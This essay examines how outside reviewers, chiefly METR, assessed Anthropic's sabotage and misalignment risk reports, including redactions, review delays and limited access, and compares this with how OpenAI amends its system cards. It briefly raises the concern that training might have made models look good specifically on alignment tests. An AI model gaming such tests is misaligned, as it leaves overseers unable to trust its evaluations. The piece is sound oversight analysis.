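Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of its strongest evidence. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, because details of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors do the same.

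METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can tell which conclusions depend on hidden material. They still have to trust METR's interpretation of that material. Much of it was ambiguous, so a second reviewer with the same access might have weighed it differently.

### What outside review adds, and when

Outside reviews led to revisions in the reasoning about models already in use, even when no new capability had appeared. Anthropic published a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in February, and METR (2026) reviewed two versions of it, from 11 February and 3 March. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, METR judged that the report generally represented its evidence clearly but could use more analysis in places. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version. METR (2026)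 also reviewed the February section on automated research, along with the changes it expected Anthropic to make to that section.

These reviews took between one and three months.

| Anthropic's assessment | Date of METR's review | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, February | 12 March | About 1 month |
| Automated research section, February | 8 May | More than 2 months |
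| Misalignment section, August | 20 October | 67 days |
| Automated research section, August | 5 November | 83 days |

The evidence is older than these figures suggest. The August report described the company as it stood on 15 July, so readers waited 113 days from that date for METR's judgement on automated research. If time horizons double every four months, they would almost double during that wait. The May review excluded Mythos Preview, which selected organisations had been using for a month. A review this late can correct the reasoning in the next report but can't inform the original decision to deploy the model.

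A faster review has to rely more on what the company supplies. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days before its release and ran a few of its own tests. It based its preliminary assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final text.

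Access varied even among reviews of the same report. METR's staff had extensive internal data when they reviewed the section on automated research. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and they called their review relatively lightweight. They could check whether the eight claims followed from the stated evidence but could not check the evidence itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, but it made no redactions, and its comments did not change any of their conclusions.

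The access given for the cybersecurity incidents should be wider still. METR has an initial eight weeks to investigate, can talk to employees about confidential matters, and can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Preparing that access led Anthropic to find the fourth incident before METR had begun its work. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

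Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not, so the outside reviews came from separate agreements between METR and the company. Anthropic also included a review by Claude in the report. According to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that training might have made models look good specifically on the alignment tests. The concern is sensible, but Claude's review cannot replace an independent one because Claude is the system being assessed.

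Writing such assessments also takes a long time. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 took six months and required information from hundreds of people (Bowman, 2025, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*). Anthropic (2025) based the pilot largely on evidence up to 20 August and published it in October. Later reports could build on that work, but the August 2026 report still ran to 186 pages. A company that wants to correct one claim within days needs a way to do so without reissuing the whole document.

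### How OpenAI amends its system cards

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model and has often amended older cards through addenda. The 2025 addenda covered image generation in GPT-4o, the coding agent Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, and GPT-5.1. Each accompanied a new feature, product or model, and none reported that an unchanged model had turned out to be more capable than its original card stated.

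OpenAI publishes later findings, such as its July 2026 account of failures in a long-running internal model, in separate posts. Someone who consults a card to decide whether a model is suitable for a product may therefore miss evidence that appeared afterwards. OpenAI could easily add a dated note to the card that links to the new finding and identifies the claim it affects.

The comparison between the two companies is limited because an addendum to a system card has a narrower purpose than a Risk Report covering several models. Most other developers publish too little to allow even a limited comparison. Google DeepMind's case about scheming received a detailed outside review, but the company does not appear to have published a revised version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over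 the same four weeks. It gives an outside view of all four companies, but a single assessment cannot show how any of them revises its argument.

Outsiders cannot count the revisions that companies make privately. A developer might retest an old model, find a dangerous ability and tighten its safeguards without telling anyone, and its public record would look the same as that of a developer that never retested. Anthropic has publicly admitted more mistakes than most developers, partly because it publishes more. The number of published corrections is therefore a poor measure of how well companies maintain their safety arguments.
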